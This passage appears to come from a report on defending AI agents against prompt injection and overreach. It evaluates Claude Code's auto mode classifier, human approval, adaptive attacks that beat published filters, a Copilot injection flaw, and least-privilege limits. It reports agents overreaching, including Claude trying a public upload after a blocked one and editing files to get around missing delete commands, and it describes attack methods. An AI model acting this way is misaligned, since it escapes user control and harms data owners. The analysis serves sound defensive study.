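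In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, when one user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

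### What happens after a denial

The session continues after a denial. Claude receives the denial as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

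Claude can continue after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, but each retry also gives an overreaching agent another chance. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions on average. If a session reaches either limit, the agent has therefore probably met the same obstacle repeatedly or kept trying to overreach.

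An unattended run may have no user to ask. Auto mode originally ended such runs when they reached the limit. In the current version, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

Auto mode also fails closed in most cases. Anthropic's servers now perform the check for many sessions, and Claude Code denies an action if they return no verdict. This is safer than the default for inference hooks, which let a request through when the company's server doesn't answer.

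Claude can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The subagent receives Claude's instruction as if it were a user's request, so anything in it would appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, as well as each action the subagent takes. It also reviews the work when the subagent finishes, in case an injection took over the subagent partway through. If this final review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it.

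### People compared with the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In a specially built test environment, they approved or refused Claude's requests. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command caused no harm.

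The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also grew less careful, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

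The result is good evidence that people who have to approve a long series of requests miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence about programmers protecting their own work. The testers had no customers or data of their own at risk, and they may not have known what was normal for the project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The study also compares only detection and doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused.

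People might check Claude's actions more carefully if it asked them less often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from disagreements about how to do the job, but it suggests that users read plans before approving them.

The 89% figure also comes from commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real overreaching actions, where the danger depended on what the user had meant. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

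### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude Code took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

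This comparison involves real work, but Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode, so engineers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest systems, where any mistake would score higher. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

A figure from Gusto, a payroll company, is even harder to interpret. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier was useful without getting in the way. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

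### Attacks on the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and where data was going. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

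Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. If their miss rate also started at 12%, the reported changes would leave it just under 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from memorising the shared attacks. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

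Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how often indirect injection attacks succeed. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful only if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. It tested OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, on the same scenarios.

| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
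|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass, without auto mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access, without Auto-review | 19.03% |

The second row makes the first much weaker evidence for auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Claude itself was already resisting nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test supports a claim about Claude Code as a whole, but provides very little evidence of what the classifier adds.

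Repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent tests either. If attacks fail in all of 72 independent scenarios, they could still succeed at least once in ten attempts in up to about 4% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode.

The gap between Claude and Codex is probably too large to be chance, but several choices could have affected its size. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at "high". Both agents used Trajectory Labs' browser connection, which lacked the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, and the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Within Codex, Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds,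 from 137 to 42 out of 720. This is clearer evidence for automated review than the Claude results, because Claude's rate of successful attacks was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

Willison (2026), commenting on these figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, says that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but that the injection results need more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside researcher had got code to run despite auto mode. The researcher did so in only a handful of trials, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

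### Testing the classifier without relying on the model

Anthropic's injection test can't show whether an attack failed because the classifier caught the harmful action or because the model never proposed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking for the classifier's verdict whether or not the attack would have fooled the model. Sharma and Lin's team is separate from the one behind the constitutional classifiers.

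They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Meta tested Prompt Guard 2. In one, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires changing the amount of one standing order. The notice also contains an injected instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool and differ only in the details passed to it.

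For each task, the team generated many tool calls that the task didn't need, and got the agent to propose them. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. They compared auto mode with four research systems:

- Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would approve a call.
- Progent writes a list of permitted tools and details for each task, then updates it as results arrive.
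- CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and limits its use accordingly.
- AC4A writes an access policy at the start of each task.

The table gives the results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions.

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Injected attacks allowed | Legitimate calls refused, of 316 | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 4 to 8 | −3.4 points |
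| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 17 | −11.3 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 42 | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 102 | −21.6 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 93 | −35.1 points |

Auto mode was the most permissive of the five, but it also refused the fewest legitimate calls. It allowed almost as much as a simple list of the tools each task needs, which would let through 35.5% by the same measure. Progent's result suggests that a tighter defence doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks completed. However, the systems ran with different agents, so that column is only roughly comparable.

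The figures for auto mode are also less certain than the others. Sharma, Lin and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the agent which call to propose, and they tested each call without the steps that would normally come before it. The agent never proposed some of the calls, so the classifier never judged them. When the team put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed everything, presumably because it treated the message as authorisation. AgentDojo covers banking, travel and office work, whereas Anthropic wrote most of the default rules for code and servers.

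Even so, the 74 attacks show how much auto mode depends on the model it supervises. An injection succeeds only if the model proposes the harmful action and the classifier allows it. Suppose the model follows the injected instructions in 0.09% of attacks, as in the Trajectory Labs test, and the classifier allows 12.7% of the resulting actions, as in *Ajar*. If the two failures are independent, about one attack in 9,000 succeeds, far too few to expect any in 720 attempts. If the model followed the instructions in 19% of attacks, about one in 40 would succeed with the same classifier.

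### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for overreach with no attacker involved. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches or stored files, and restart services. Each request had a definite correct answer, but there were similar targets nearby that the user hadn't authorised. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers that also includes a colleague's job.

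Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The second row follows from tier 2, which exempts those edits from the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead. In many real projects, changing such a file would have no immediate effect, and the programmer could undo it. But some companies control their servers through such files, and an edit there could be as serious as a command.

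The 70.3% is more troubling because the classifier checked those actions and still allowed most of them. Its restricted view probably contributed. A command to delete one named branch looks routine unless the classifier knows who owns the branch. That information is usually in a tool result, and Anthropic removes tool results to keep injections away from the classifier.

Auto mode blocked more actions when the requests involved live systems instead of development ones. The share of unsafe actions that got through fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

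Ji and colleagues don't regard their 81% miss rate as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. They chose requests at the edge of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. They also tested only one model and ran each request once, using the version of auto mode available in April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Neither figure predicts the miss rate at a particular company, which depends heavily on how precisely its engineers word their requests and how often their work is adjacent to someone else's.

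### From code to other work

Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so a wrong verdict does less damage. Claude Code users can do some of this by combining auto mode with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses commands can use.

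On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations. The August results all come from Claude Code, where version control can reverse many bad edits, but there is no similar way to reverse a sent email.

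## Detectors against attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections come from fixed test sets, in which each attack gets one try and was often written for an older system. A real attacker can revise a blocked text and send it again, learning a little from each verdict about what the detector catches. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no filter in front of it, obeyed none of a fixed set of injections but 75% of those the attacker could keep revising.

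### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran that test as part of an attack on twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

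Four of the twelve were filters: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, a similar small classifier called PIGuard, and Model Armor, the Google service that Apigee uses. The team tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo. An automated search could try up to 800 injections per case. After each try, it received the agent's response and the detector's verdict and confidence score. It did not need access to the model's internals.

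The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The number of tries is the median among successful searches, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
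| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search succeeded in 71% of cases. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would remain robust if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

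Prompt Guard 2 did little even against the fixed attack, although Meta reported that it prevented 81.2% of attacks in the same benchmark. The two teams may have used different thresholds or planted instructions. A stricter threshold might not help much against the adaptive attacks, because many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful out of context, and flagging them would mean flagging more harmless text too.

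The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of cases with either no filter or Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with ProtectAI. The higher figure for ProtectAI probably doesn't mean the filter helped the attacker, since the team left out some cases for that detector and the search's results vary considerably from run to run.

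The other eight defences didn't do much better. Two mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model to the user's request, but adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least 95% of the time. Attacks on three models trained to resist them succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

### People against the same filters

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was running. Both the participants and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and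 the other two did worse than the search.

The contest's success rates per submission are harder to use. With Prompt Guard 2 in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. For GPT-5 Mini at medium reasoning effort, the rates were 1.3% with the filter and 1.4% without it. The contest awarded more points for shorter texts, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations after they succeeded, which could raise the rate in some challenges and not others. Participants' skill also varied. These figures give no sign that the filter made attacks harder, but they can't measure the size of its effect.

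### How realistic the attackers were

Hiding a detector's confidence score from attackers gives a company only limited protection, because anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI's detector and see the scores on a private copy. A support assistant that blocks a message shows at most a refusal, but an attacker who guesses which detector the company uses can test as many versions of the message as necessary on a private copy before sending anything.

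Nasr and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with a different task and compares the tool calls. Against an agent using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of how it worked. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded.

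A second objection is that these attacks take too much effort, since an attacker who sent 800 malicious tickets to one support desk would probably attract attention. But the search rarely needed that many tries, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defence, not how much effort that would take. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how well a filter works against someone who sends a known attack to a thousand companies. They consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence and expect them to stop some of those attacks.

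The agents also worked in a simulated office and used models from 2025. Adaptive attacks would probably succeed less often against agents using a newer model that resists injection better, but the filter would be no harder to fool.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each try has the same chance *s* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

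If a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model follows every injection that gets through, an attacker with 20 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success per try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |

Real tries aren't independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate of the attacker's success too high or too low. Sending the same text to the same classifier again normally gives the same score, so a retry helps only if the attacker changes something. Some goals may also be impossible however often the attacker tries. If 5% of planned attacks always work and the rest never do, 20 tries at one plan still have only a 5% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each block is more likely to succeed on later tries than on the first.

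Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt were independent and had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. With a 0.06% chance, which also rounds to 0.1%, that would fall to just under 6%, so we can't tell from these figures whether the attackers learned from their failures.

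They also measure the model's own resistance to injections, not a filter's miss rate. If a filter misses 5% of injections and the model follows 0.1% of those it receives, a single try succeeds 0.005% of the time, and at least one of 100 tries succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Without the filter, the chance over 100 tries would be 9.5%. But if the model follows half of the injections it receives, the chance over 100 tries is 92% even with the filter. Under these assumptions, a filter makes the most difference against persistent attackers when the model behind it already rarely follows injections.

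Retrying also leaves evidence. An attacker facing a filter that catches 95% of attempts sets off 19 alarms on average before the first success. If the company blocks a sender after three alarms, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the block falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). David C recommends logging enough to notice these early attempts, because attackers probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls may reveal them early.

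Attackers can get around sender blocking by opening new accounts or practising on a private copy of the detector, and an injection on a web page has no sender to block. Blocking can also shut out honest customers. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, about 8% of customers who each sent 100 messages would trigger three or more alarms. A company could avoid most of these mistaken blocks by having staff review each account first.

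### The Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An unauthorised attacker could use "AI command injection" to make Copilot disclose information over a network, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, a score based on how serious an attack could be rather than on the number of victims.

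Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's Russian-language entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. GCVE, another vulnerability database, records that the flaw affected only a service that Microsoft hosts, so customers had nothing to install. They also had no software of their own to inspect, so they had to rely on Microsoft's word that the repair worked. Microsoft's finding that nobody exploited the flaw depends on its ability to recognise a successful injection, which can look like ordinary use.

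These entries don't explain what Microsoft changed or which safeguards Copilot had at the time, so the case doesn't show how often any filter fails. It does show that a large company's finished product had an injection flaw that could have leaked data. Both databases file the flaw under categories developed for older kinds of injection. Programmers usually fix those by neutralising special characters, which doesn't work for a language model.

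Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another Copilot flaw in May 2026. It has the same title as the 2025 advisory, but the two flaws may have had different causes.

### Can anyone stop prompt injection?

Some vendors market detection as a way to prevent attacks. Akamai describes its Firewall for AI as "stopping threats all over the kill chain". The kill chain is a security term for the stages of an attack, from the first probing to the theft of data. Akamai argues, in part, that attackers test a guardrail's boundaries before the real attack, so detecting them early can stop it. The alarm arithmetic supports this argument only for attackers who practise on the live system rather than elsewhere.

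Others value filters mainly because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the rest of the system. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), written for the gateway company Zuplo, objects to the verb "blocks" because it implies a guarantee, while the product stops each attack only with some probability. A detector that catches 95% of attempts only delays an attacker who keeps trying. The article still recommends buying one and putting fixed controls behind it. Zuplo sells such controls and can add Akamai's firewall to its gateway, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

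Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which can cover software flaws that nobody can properly fix but are "at best a safety net". It also points out that a small filter may miss a disguised instruction that the larger model behind it can follow, while a filter as capable as that model makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat goes too far when it claims researchers have proven that guardrails will always be vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues showed that particular defences failed, which is strong evidence about current products but doesn't prove that all future ones will fail.

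David C is almost as pessimistic and gives more practical advice. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. The company that runs the system bears the remaining risk. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the company can't tolerate that risk.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and it includes an agent that can click and type for the user. To find weaknesses before outside attackers do, OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. This model can simulate the agent's reaction and read its hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't do. It found types of attack that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside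 reports had identified, and OpenAI used them to train a more resistant version. OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, but it doesn't publish success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

OWASP (2026) published its latest list of risks in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. The ranking is weaker evidence than this advice. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking, and data on 7,714 incidents for 25%. On incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent it, so that fewer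 successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if attackers still found older methods easier, or if many injections went unnoticed.

The NCSC, OpenAI and OWASP therefore agree that no product should be expected to stop every injection. The value of a 95% detection rate depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If each success produces one abusive answer, stopping 95% of attempts prevents about 95% of the damage. But if a single success exposes the whole customer database, the retry table is a better guide to the risk than the detection rate.

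### Limits that don't depend on detection

The most common advice is to give the model only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. David C cites a simple version of this rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's ticket, the support assistant could do only what the stranger could, such as check the stranger's own order. It couldn't send anyone another customer's records, however persuasive the ticket was.

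The parcel complaint shows why this is hard to apply strictly. The assistant has to email the delivery company after reading the customer's message, but the customer has no right to send email in the name of the company running the assistant. A developer could allow one standard form that goes to one fixed address and contains only the order number. This would be less flexible than free-form email, but an attacker could control little of its content.

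Limiting what an assistant can access can also restore a filter's value. Suppose the assistant can read 50,000 customer records, the filter catches 95% of attacks, and the model obeys the rest. An attacker who makes 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of getting all 50,000 records. If the assistant can open only the record for the ticket it is handling, those 20 tries expose one record on average, compared with 20 without the filter. The filter again prevents 95% of the damage, because each successful attack exposes only one record.

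OWASP shares this concern and moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third on its list. The term means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP recommends fewer tools, narrower tools and human approval for irreversible actions. The auto mode study showed that approval works badly when there are many requests, so a company should save it for the few that matter most. According to SC Media, OWASP also warns against relying only on instructions in the system prompt to enforce a policy. A check in the email software, for example, can block emails to outsiders even if the model ignores an instruction not to send them.

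Network limits control where software can send data. Claude Code's sandbox lets an agent write only inside its project folder and blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic, this also reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent can work without asking as long as it stays inside those limits. A stricter filter, by contrast, usually interrupts people more often. Anthropic also advises keeping passwords and access keys outside the sandbox so that the agent can't leak them.

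A third approach is to keep untrusted text from influencing important decisions. David C says that marking the text inside the prompt can make injection harder, but Nasr and colleagues beat one version of this defense in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some systems instead fix the plan before the model reads any outside text, so that nothing in the text can add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these systems, including CaMeL, out of their tests because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

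That protection limits what the agent can do. The support assistant may have to open the order to find which delivery company to write to, and a system with a fixed plan has to allow for that in advance. CaMeL also blocked about a third of legitimate calls in the *Ajar* test.

A developer can also have a separate agent read the ticket and pass on only a few facts. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent gives more weight to the report than to the ticket, because any injection that gets into the report then gains that weight too. Limiting the report to fixed fields reduces this risk. Unlike a free-text summary, a field that accepts only an eight-digit order number has no room for an instruction.

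### When fixed limits fail

File and network limits can stop attacks that contain nothing for a classifier to flag, such as the phishing exercise in which Claude Code leaked an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often employees would fall for a similar trick.

The exercise nearly caused a second problem when Anthropic's staff shared the prompt in the company's internal Slack, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, they added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Investigating an injection can therefore spread it, so security staff need to keep copies where no agent will read them.

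Network limits can fail too. When Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account, its network filter was working as designed, because Anthropic's service was an approved address. Anthropic now advises treating an approved address as permission to use every function there. For example, if the support assistant can upload files to a popular file-sharing service, it can upload them to anyone's account there.

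Anthropic's fix is a proxy that limits uploads to the user's own session. The proxy has to run inside Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment where its code runs, because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

A rule can also run too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files trigger code before the user had confirmed that the folder was safe. Claude Code was acting on some of the project's settings before it asked for confirmation. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

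Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up while the components Anthropic wrote itself failed, including the network proxy in the Cowork case. A company building its own controls should probably expect the same and test its custom rules more than the standard components.

When someone finds a gap in a fixed rule, an engineer can close it and confirm that the same request no longer works. Retraining a detector on one missed attack doesn't guarantee that it will catch the next variation. But until an engineer closes the gap in a rule, anyone who knows about it may get through every time, whereas a detector might still catch some of their attempts.

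Anthropic groups the Cowork leak with the phishing exercise as cases where a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. This is less convincing for Cowork, because the instructions were hidden in a file, and a filter that scanned the file before Claude read it might have flagged them.
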